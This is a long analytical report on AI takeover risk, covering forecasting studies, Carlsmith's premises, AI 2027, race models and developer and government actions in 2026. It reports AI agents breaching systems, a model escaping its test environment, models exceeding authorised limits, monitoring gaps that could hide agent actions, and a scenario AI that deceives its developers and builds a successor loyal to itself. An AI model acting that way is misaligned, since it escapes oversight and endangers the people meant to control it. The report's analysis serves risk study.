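We only know about the cases that somebody detected. Anthropic found its breaches because it looked for them, and other developers may have similar ones in records that nobody has checked. The known cases probably aren't typical of everyday AI behavior, since most come from tests in which developers told models to hack something and switched off safeguards. But the agents that started the first message board in May were doing ordinary training tasks, so the problem also occurs outside hacking tests.

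Even the best-documented case has gaps. There was too much material for Wijk and colleagues to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes, and they can't rule out that it misled them. They couldn't question the internal model. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from their account, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

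Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how training produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. According to The Decoder, METR wants future independent investigations to examine both questions, although doing so could take weeks or months and would require much deeper access to the developer's models and records.

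## Surveys, forecasts and scenario exercises

Estimates of the danger that an AI could overpower a whole society depend heavily on judgement, because nobody has seen one try. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about this danger.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a project in which participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing online and on video calls, and revising their forecasts. Half were "concerned" about AI. They were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The other half were nine superforecasters and two specialists who were sceptical. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the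 typical concerned participant spent 31.

They were estimating the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100:

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even the small change in estimates had little to do with the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three said this was because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

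Rosenberg and colleagues chose the participants because they disagreed, so neither median shows what experts in general believe. The project took place long before AI agents could work alone for hours or break into companies. It also defined catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse in which the population or the world economy stayed tiny for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive in a working economy wouldn't count. One reader of the results thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI in general.

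### Why eight weeks of argument changed so little

The two sides understood each other's arguments and could summarise them well. They also disagreed little about the next few years. Rosenberg and colleagues asked them to look for *cruxes*, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds as much as possible. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

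An example shows why even a good crux resolves so little disagreement. Suppose a sceptic puts the risk at 1% and sees a 20% chance of a worrying discovery by 2030. The discovery would raise the estimate to 3.4%, and its absence would lower it to 0.4%. The sceptic takes the evidence seriously, since the discovery would more than triple the estimate, but would still put the risk far below 20%.

The sceptics said that real demonstrations would persuade them more than theoretical arguments. There have since been some, including the self-copying experiments and the attack on Hugging Face. Other evidence would matter mainly to one side or the other. The questions most likely to change the concerned group's minds were about progress in alignment research, while those most likely to change the sceptics' minds were about lethal technologies and AIs seeking power in harmful ways.

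Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people in over 95% of economically important kinds of mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics thought AI would also need strong physical abilities to do this, or that people would still be necessary for a long list of tasks. The sceptics therefore seem to accept that AI will reach the useful level this century, but to put the takeover threshold much higher.

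Rosenberg and colleagues trace the gap to four long-term disagreements: how soon AI will be far better than humans at everything relevant, how often AIs will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone will remain difficult even for an advanced AI, and how well society will respond. The second is about AIs' goals, while the other three are about the capability gap and the takeover threshold.

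The groups almost agreed about the longer term. The concerned group gave a 40% chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people very unhappy within the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. A sceptic who expects the danger to arrive slowly may therefore still think it is large. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

The disagreement rested on different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived, and was more willing to trust an argument with several steps. Neither starting point is obviously wrong, and it is hard to see what could settle the matter by 2030. Participants on both sides also said they would learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds. This may be sensible, since peers might have seen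 new evidence, but it means that a group's shared estimate reflects less independent thought than its size suggests.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts public statements by experts in a way that fits these results. Supporters of the dominance doctrine expect the first developer of superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage and keep control of its AI. Supporters of the extinction doctrine expect similarly fast progress but think the developer will lose control. Under the replacement doctrine, AI takes over much human work without giving anybody the power to defeat everyone else. The first two camps can therefore agree that a large lead would be enough to take over the world, and disagree only about whether a human would control the AI. Amadori and colleagues admit that many experts hedge between the camps.

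### Carlsmith's six premises

In a 2021 report, Carlsmith split the argument that power-seeking AI would cause a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AIs that are highly capable, make plans and understand their strategic position | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
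| It is much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's six probabilities gives about 5%. The summary *Power-seeking AI and existential risk* records that he raised his estimate to more than 10% a year later.

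The fifth premise bears most directly on how easily AI could take control. Carlsmith thinks that even after AIs have sought power and done enormous damage, people are slightly more likely than not to keep or regain control. If the chance of losing control for good were 5% and his other figures stayed the same, the total would be about 0.6%. At 90%, it would be about 12%. The early premises also affect the total, and they look more likely to be true now than in 2021. Treating the first two as certain and keeping Carlsmith's other figures gives about 10%.

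The experts who reviewed the report gave estimates of the total risk that ranged from less than one in a million to more than three in four. Soares, at the high end, agreed in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that the risk was at least 5% but thought that figure "much too low".

One of his concerns was that multiplying a chain of premises makes catastrophe look as if it needs everything to go wrong. If six things must go wrong, each with a probability of 50%, the chance of catastrophe is 0.5^6, or about 1.6%. But one could equally list six things that must go right for people to stay safe. At 50% each, the chance of safety is 1.6% and catastrophe is nearly certain. Both calculations are correct, given their premises. The result can mislead if the list leaves out other routes to the same end, or if the person estimating each step doesn't really imagine that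 all the earlier ones have happened. Carlsmith's chain is most useful for finding the step at which two people disagree. For example, two people whose totals are 1% and 50% may agree about everything except alignment.

### AI 2027 and tabletop exercises

A scenario describes concrete events where a chain of premises stays abstract. The best known is AI 2027, which Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. They wrote it one period at a time, asking at each point what would probably happen next, and drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. In such an exercise, people play roles such as the US president, the head of an AI company, the Chinese government and the AIs. The players say what they would do over the next few months, an organiser decides what happens as a result, and the next round begins.

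In the story, an American company called OpenBrain uses AIs to speed up its own research. By the autumn of 2027, a model called Agent-4 does most of the research. The staff conclude that it has probably been deceiving them, but a Chinese rival is only months behind. In one of the two endings, the company patches Agent-4 and keeps using it. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of the company.

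At this step AI gains the upper hand, though it doesn't start killing people until 2030. Agent-5 seems loyal and is extremely useful, so the government and the armed forces come to depend on it, and it never has to force its way out of a data centre. In the other ending, the company isolates Agent-4 and goes back to models whose reasoning people can read, and humans stay in charge.

The scenario therefore combines a small lead over rivals with an easy takeover. Takeover is easy because Agent-4's most useful job, building better AI, also lets it choose the next AI's goals. A developer who doubted the rest of the scenario could still conclude that an AI under suspicion shouldn't design its own replacement.

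The story is much weaker evidence of how likely a takeover is. Detail makes a story easier to imagine but less likely to come true, since every extra step also has to happen. But a takeover could happen in many other ways that nobody has written down, so it is more likely than this particular story. In tabletop exercises, the organisers also decide how capable the AIs are and whether their hacking works. If the AIs won nine games out of ten, that might reflect the rules more than the real chance of a takeover. The exercises are better evidence of how people behave, such as whether players who know the risks still press on when a rival is close behind.

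### Warnings from inside the companies

By the autumn of 2026, some of the most alarming forecasts came from people who build AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argued for slower development, partly because of the attack on Hugging Face. He imagined a swarm of agents as badly aligned as those in the attack but more capable. He worried that within six to twelve months such a swarm could take over "the entire internet" with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

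Amodei was warning about what agents might be able to do if AI progress kept accelerating, and he gave no probability that they would do it. The outcome he described also falls well short of humanity losing control for good. A lasting botnet would give AIs somewhere to run where no single company could switch them off, which is much of what Karnofsky's AIs needed from a headquarters. But people would still operate the power stations and could disconnect machines, though the losses would be great. The damage Amodei mentions would be less than the trillion dollars in Carlsmith's fourth premise.

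A few days earlier, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10%. He also said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that he was giving his personal view and considered the risk from existing models low. He was responding to the resignation of his colleague Jacob Coxon, who put the chance of extinction within a decade at 10%, according to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate*.

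Hubinger's figure is more than 80 times the sceptics' final estimate in 2023, and it covers a much shorter period. He knows far more about current AI than the sceptics did, which is a reason to take him seriously. But he and Coxon worked at the same company and had presumably heard many of the same arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate studies would be. Neither published a calculation that others could check. Extinction is only one way of losing control, so someone who shared Hubinger's view might put the chance of a takeover higher.

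Christiano, who in 2014 had expected governments to confiscate the assets of a firm that suddenly became dominant, was also worried. Zvi writes in *AI #195* that AIs capable of overthrowing governments might arrive within a year if trends continue, though they might not, and that Christiano went on a podcast to warn about this.

### The November argument about a handover

In November 2026, company leaders argued publicly about whether people should ever let AI run society. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in a post that "people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence" and that this requirement should limit AI progress (quoted in The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*).

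In an essay on 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, found it "hard to imagine" humanity controlling AI that improved itself without limits, or AI a thousand times more capable than people in every field, even if people wanted to. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* also quotes his view that a better outcome is possible if the industry changes course. Wang wrote just after an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with the help of the company's AI. In a passage quoted in ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026), he argued that AI research is "much less intellectually demanding" than such a proof, so AI would soon be able to do that research alone. This may underestimate the difficulty, because AI research, unlike a proof, needs data centres and months-long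 training runs.

When Elon Musk declared that superintelligence was here, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that no car can yet drive itself everywhere, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes his post in full, along with a reader's reply that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. LeCun's examples are good evidence that AI is still poor at learning physical skills, but an AI could be very good at hacking, persuasion or research without them.

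Amodei joined in on 25 November, after Axios reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity might eventually have to hand certain decisions to superintelligent systems. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He argued that an AI driving a car or designing a cancer drug is doing a task, but that governing should stay with democratic institutions even if AI could do it better (NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces much of the post). He also wrote that Anthropic did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models entirely by itself. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that in late 2024 he predicted AI systems "will be the leaders", giving orders to humans and other AIs.

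These statements are better evidence of what company leaders are willing to promise than of what will happen. Altman, Wang and Amodei all oppose a handover, and they all have products to sell. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reports that Amodei accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". If Kulveit and colleagues are right that people could lose their influence just because ordinary tasks are automated, Amodei's distinction between tasks and government is also hard to maintain.

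Dean Ball makes much the same point in *The Silent Consensus*, an essay on OpenAI's website that gives his own views. He thinks many people in the technology industry quietly expect competition to end human control of the economy, though this is his impression and not a survey finding. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Altman also said avoiding a handover would mean dealing with competitive pressure and with both accidental and deliberate transfers of control. Meanwhile, OpenAI and its rivals had kept releasing more advanced models.

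## How competition affects what developers can afford to spend on safety

The competitive pressure that Altman mentioned limits how much safety work a developer can do. The limit depends on how close the developer's rivals are and how bad it thinks it would be if one of them won.

### A race in which precautions cost points

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, put this into a simple model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of

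c − s

builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can win only by going below s − Δ. It therefore compares two options:

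- **Stay behind:** the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the rival.
- **Cut precautions and win:** the rival succeeds with a probability just under s − Δ, which is worth almost s − Δ.

Cutting precautions pays only if

s − Δ > s(1 − e), or s > Δ ÷ e.

The leader can therefore raise its safety level to its lead divided by the enmity (Δ ÷ e), up to a maximum of 1, without giving the rival a reason to undercut it. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the risk of disaster is 0.8. If it is 0.6 ahead, the risk is 0.4. If enmity falls to 0.5, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.4, and a lead of 0.6 allows complete safety.

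This agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' formula, although they don't write out the rival's comparison. The formula describes the safest stable outcome, but less safe ones also exist when enmity is below 1. For example, with an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader could settle at a safety level of about 0.3 and the rival at 0.1, and neither would gain by changing its choice alone.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum. If the maximum is 2, differences in skill can be up to twice as large as the most a team could gain by dropping all its precautions. Their formulas then give these risks of disaster at an enmity of 1:

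| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually means more danger, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, the best of many teams is likely to be good enough to win without taking risks.

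More surprisingly, teams in this model are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A leader that learns its rival is just behind gains a reason to cut its precautions. But if enmity between teams is low and skill matters little, knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own.

The model leaves out a lot. It assumes that teams choose once, can't make agreements, and, if they lose, get only whatever they gain from the winner's success. The last assumption is reasonable if the first powerful AI gives its owner control over everyone else. If it doesn't, losing is less bad, enmity is lower, and a team with the same lead can take more precautions. Developers who think the takeover threshold is low may therefore feel the most pressure to cut corners, even though they have the most reason to be careful.

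### How long a lead lasts

Suppose a developer is four months ahead, and safety work slows it to 80% of its rival's pace. It loses a fifth of a month of its lead every month, so the lead lasts

4 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 20 months.

At 50% of the rival's pace the lead lasts 8 months, and if the leader stops completely it lasts 4.

How much safety work a lead allows depends on how much progress slows when a developer moves computers from research to safety. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) assumes that, at a given level of capability, the pace of progress grows with the square root of the computing power spent on research. If so, the leader could move 36% of its research computers to safety work and keep 80% of its former pace, because √0.64 = 0.8. Moving 75% would halve its pace. A fairly small lead would then allow a lot of testing. If progress were instead proportional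 to computing power, the leader could move only 20% of its research computers to keep 80% of its pace, or 50% to keep half.

However, a developer can use up its lead only once, and it may not know how large the lead is. The calculation also assumes that the rival doesn't speed up by copying the leader.

### What one careful company achieves

Gan uses this assumption in a larger model of three companies. The model covers the period from an AI that can do machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company divides its computing power among customers, research into more capable AI, and safety.

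Racing companies put half their computing power into research and get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule held them all to the pace that was jointly best for them, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%. Companies race because one that slows down is less likely to win the market, and because each bears only part of the danger its speed creates.

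Spending more on safety without slowing down helps much less. If every company had to put a quarter of its computing power into safety, the chance of catastrophe would still be about 54%. If only one company adopted the slower pace, its rivals would slow down too, but not as much.

These figures don't measure how dangerous the real race is. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of competition so that racing companies would choose to use half their computing power for research. Gan also assumes that the danger ends once the most capable AI arrives. Comparing one company's restraint with a common rule seems more informative than any single number, though the comparison depends on the same assumptions.

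Fear of catastrophe alone might be enough to slow companies down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* and find that both race if the danger is low, and that racing is no longer stable if the danger is high. For dangers in between, either racing or going slowly can be stable, so the firms might do either, depending on what each expects the other to do.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. It argues that the risk of a shared catastrophe doesn't deter a company from going first, because the company would be hurt just as much if it let a rival go first and the rival caused the catastrophe. This is right if the rival would build an equally dangerous AI anyway, but not if waiting would make the rival's AI safer or persuade the rival to wait too.

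### Should a country race?

Governments face a similar choice. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) criticises the case for racing, which assumes that AI at least as capable as the best humans in every mental skill is feasible soon, that whoever alone controls it will have a decisive strategic advantage, that it matters a great deal who gains that advantage, and that somebody else is racing or soon will be. On these assumptions, a democracy that holds back could end up under the power of a dictatorship.

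Advocates of racing can also argue that faster progress brings medical and economic benefits sooner, and that a developer that slowed down would gain less safety than it hoped, because researchers learn to align powerful AI partly by studying it and getting it to help.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the belief that AI would give the winner a decisive advantage drives the race and also makes it extremely dangerous. A decisive advantage requires a sudden leap, because rivals could keep up with gradual improvement, and developers would be most likely to lose control during such a leap. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also threaten the country that built it if it got out of control. A rival that shared the belief might attack the data centres before the AI was finished. Even if none of this happened, the few people in charge of the AI might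 have too much power for democracy to survive.

They conclude that countries are in a trust dilemma, where each would prefer to hold back as long as the other did too, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, where each is better off racing whatever the other does. The first two rows below use the values that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give for a prisoner's dilemma. The last row illustrates what happens if racing is much more dangerous.

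| A country's choice | If the other holds back | If the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, if racing is fairly safe | 4 | 2 |
| Race, if racing is very dangerous | 2.5 | 1 |

When racing is fairly safe, it is the better choice in both columns. When it is very dangerous, the country should hold back if it is confident enough that the other will. Writing p for that probability, holding back is better if

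3p > 2.5p + 1(1 − p),

which means that p must be more than two-thirds. A country that was only 60% sure would still race, even though both countries would prefer that neither did.

Katzke and Futerman's conclusion depends on how likely a loss of control is, but they take no position on that. A government that was sure it could control its AI, protect its data centres and stay democratic would still be in the prisoner's dilemma, but it would need good reasons for being so sure.

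Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that winning the race would bring complete domination. If it wouldn't, racing offers less to gain but carries many of the same dangers. Mateusz, in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, gives the example of the Sentinelese, a few dozen to a few hundred people with stone-age tools on an island in the Bay of Bengal. They have driven off everyone who tried to establish contact. An industrial country could easily kill them, but it couldn't make them live as it wished by morally acceptable means. Mateusz recognises that outsiders have had little reason to try very hard, which weakens the example. He adds that an AI might be able to take over or wreck civilisation even if no government could use it to dominate the others.

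It is also unclear whether governments are racing. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that China didn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and Mateusz found the Chinese government more interested in particular uses of AI. If they are right, an American programme to win the race might lead China to start racing.

### Reassuring a rival

One way to reduce the pressure is to make losing less frightening. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) discusses how the United States could convince other countries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Convincing them would lower enmity in the race model. A rival that didn't expect the winner to destroy it would have less reason to cut corners on safety or attack first.

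Any government can make a promise, so Patell and Guest look for signals that would hurt an aggressive government more than a peaceful one. A government could make public commitments that would damage its reputation if it broke them, or require its AI systems to respect other countries' sovereignty. It could also try to make it very difficult or impossible for itself to attack its rivals, even if it later wanted to, though some ways of doing this depend on technology that doesn't exist.

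A decisive advantage might be worth far more to a government than any reputation, so an aggressive government could pretend to be peaceful until it had the advantage. Governments also change, and a peaceful one can't easily guarantee that its successors will be peaceful too.

Patell and Guest think restraint is more practical if rivals are uncertain. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would be the one to get it, and a 40% chance that the United States would then use it to destroy the rival. Together, these give a 10% chance that the rival is destroyed. Lowering the 40% to 20% reduces that to 5%, which may be too low to justify a war, even though the rival still doesn't trust the United States.

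In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), Katja Grace thinks people give up on coordination too easily. She notes that Altman, Musk, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all say AI is extremely dangerous but act as if competition left them no choice. They are rich, clever and well connected, and one of them was a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances. She asks what would go wrong if they agreed to pause together, and whether anyone has seriously tried to get China's leader to join them.

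Her questions are a useful challenge to anyone who assumes a race is inevitable. But a conversation among the leaders wouldn't be enough. Each would have to know that the others were keeping the agreement, and would have to deal with investors, governments and companies that hadn't signed it.

### What developers did in 2026

Anthropic's policy came to resemble the race model, in which the size of a developer's lead determines how cautious it can be. In February, Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

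In a statement signed in July, senior employees of several leading companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

Developers sometimes slowed down on their own. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model got limited access to the internet. The same month, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

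The September pause was short, and training resumed on 1 October after OpenAI had blocked internet access and set teams of agents to look for ways out, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). METR and Redwood Research later disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations hadn't checked the fixes.

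OpenAI's pauses are good evidence that a leading company will stop when something has already gone wrong, but weaker evidence of whether it would stop because of a danger it only expected.

Anthropic's delay in the autumn is a better test of how much time developers can spend on safety while competing. The company postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that US companies were rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were four months ahead, it would lose about a third of its lead in six weeks.

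Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of the delay because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, so outsiders can't check it, and the company kept releasing products in the meantime. The post still accepts that something was probably postponed, because Anthropic also mentioned a delay in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The prospectus warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

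Tech Trenches also notes that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and that Amodei said the delay had probably used up much of a several-month lead. If so, companies can choose to give up more of a lead than the simplest race model predicts. Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which rivals copy its good practices because employees and customers value them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects that by staying near the front Anthropic also encourages its rivals to race to superintelligence.

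Progress sped up despite these delays. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October and estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of help from AI. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report several caveats, including that the improvement might not extend to messier tasks. If rivals are speeding up too, a six-week pause now gives up more capability than it would have a year earlier.

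Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. There is no sign in these dates that Google had slowed down in response, although release dates are a poor guide to how fast a company is training its next model.

### Attempts at a common rule

Vonk (2026) points out in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down* that Amodei's September plan for slowing the industry down had three steps, and that Anthropic committed only to the first, which was to let outside evaluators work inside the company. The other two steps depended on other companies and governments.

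Altman, Musk and Hassabis responded favourably the same day, which fits Grace's view that getting the leaders to talk isn't the hard part. Within a week, four customers sued the three men's companies and Anthropic, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow down. The customers objected only to competitors agreeing to slow down, not to a company doing so by itself. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that Amodei had written that coordination would need a waiver from antitrust law, while Altman had said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. A government could remove the antitrust obstacle much more easily than the companies' reasons to compete.

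The US government instead chose voluntary controls. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord has no penalties and puts no agency in charge. The accord also sets no limit on how fast the companies develop AI. In Gan's model it therefore doesn't slow the race, though the audits could still make each system somewhat safer.

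After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A federal task force is also due to report on AI's risks and opportunities early in 2027.

By 2026, some companies were asking for binding rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days, with an exception for safety work. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become, and that companies would have to prove their safeguards before passing each limit.

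The waiting period shows why a rule sets each company back less when it applies to all of them. If one company stopped all its research for 60 to 90 days with every new model, a single wait would use up half to three-quarters of a four-month lead. In practice it would lose less, since its researchers could carry on with older models. If every American company had to wait, their relative positions would change little. They would still lose ground to China, but Amodei estimates that Chinese models are up to six to twelve months behind, which would leave room for several such waits.

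David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture" and argued that large companies could absorb the costs while smaller developers of specialised models couldn't. This objection is stronger against audits and assessments for every model than against a waiting period for only the most advanced ones. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new law.

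Companies would also need to agree on what to measure. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures for his company's *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text before developers train it further. He suggested that each company commit not to cross a common limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures in reply, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. One is that loss doesn't reflect the later training that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems. A company could stay within the limit and still make its AI much more capable.

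Publishing these figures is more likely to help if the companies also commit to a limit. Companies that have agreed to one need to know whether the others are keeping to it, and Gan notes that in Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slower pace. Without a limit, a leader might mainly learn from the figures how little time it has to spare. Knowledge of rivals' capabilities increases the danger in the 2013 model, where teams can't make agreements and so can use what they learn only to decide how many risks to take.

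## What each answer means for building a constrained AI that follows instructions

The size of a developer's lead limits how long it can spend on safety, and the takeover threshold determines how much can go wrong before people lose control. The lead can be large or small and the threshold low or high, which gives four cases. If the threshold is low, an AI only slightly ahead of the rest could probably take control, while if it is high, an AI would need an overwhelming advantage. A developer succeeds if its AI either doesn't try to take control or can't get past its constraints.

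| Case | How many developers must succeed | Can they learn from failures? | How much delay can they afford? | Can other AIs act as a check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gap, low threshold | The leader, and later anyone its AI can't hold off | Only before the leader's AI crosses the threshold | Up to the length of the lead | Hardly at all |
| Small gap, low threshold | Everyone near the front | Very little | A few weeks, unless all slow down together | Only if they can defend faster than others attack |
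| Large gap, high threshold | Mainly the leader | Yes, until the lead outgrows the threshold | Up to the length of the lead | Mostly the leader's own older or narrower AIs |
| Small gap, high threshold | Enough to outweigh the failures | Yes, unless many AIs fail together | Little alone, but mistakes cost less | Yes, unless they conspire |

If the gap is large and the threshold is low, roughly as Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe, only the leading developer has to succeed at first. It can use some of its lead for testing. But once its AI has crossed the threshold, people may not get the chance to study the next failure, because no other AI is strong enough to step in. Other developers will reach the same level later, so the leader's success protects people only if something stops any dangerous AI that those developers build.

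A careful developer's job is much harder if the gap is small and the threshold is low. Several companies' AIs could become able to take control within weeks of each other, and one careless company would be enough to cause a disaster. If one company delays alone, it mostly changes whose AI gets there first, so a rule that binds every company would help far more.

With a large gap and a high threshold, the leader has time and can survive some mistakes. But AIs elsewhere are too weak to restrain the leader's AI, so the leader has to rely on people, older models and specialised tools. If the lead keeps growing, the leader's AI may eventually cross even a high threshold.

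A small gap and a high threshold leave developers the most room for error. An AI that rebels faces many others that are about as capable, and developers can study what went wrong. The main dangers are that many AIs fail in the same way and that people gradually lose influence to AIs that never rebel.

Suppose five companies each have a 90% chance of success. If any single failure leads to a takeover, the risk is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. If only the leader matters, the risk is 10%. If a takeover needs at least three of the five AIs, the risk is about 0.9%. These figures assume the failures are independent, but Carlsmith thinks AIs trained with similar techniques at different companies may well turn out alike. If a shared flaw affected either all five or none, the risk would be 10% in all three cases.

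### When a lead is long enough to use

Whether a gap is large enough to matter depends on how quickly an AI could exploit it. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model a first AI that wants to disable all possible rivals and a second AI that arrives later and tries to protect itself. The first AI wins if

attack time < lag + defence time.

The attack time is how long the first AI needs to prepare and carry out its attack, and the lag is how far the second AI is behind. In the model, both AIs take the same time to become capable, so that time cancels out.

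The first AI is almost certain to win if the lag averages 60 days, an attack takes about 6 days and a defence takes about 3. If the lag averages 15 days and an attack takes about 30, its chance falls to about 0.3%. The best open models lag the best closed ones by four months, which would be decisive against an AI at the open models' level unless the attack took longer than that. But the leader's closest rival might be only weeks behind.

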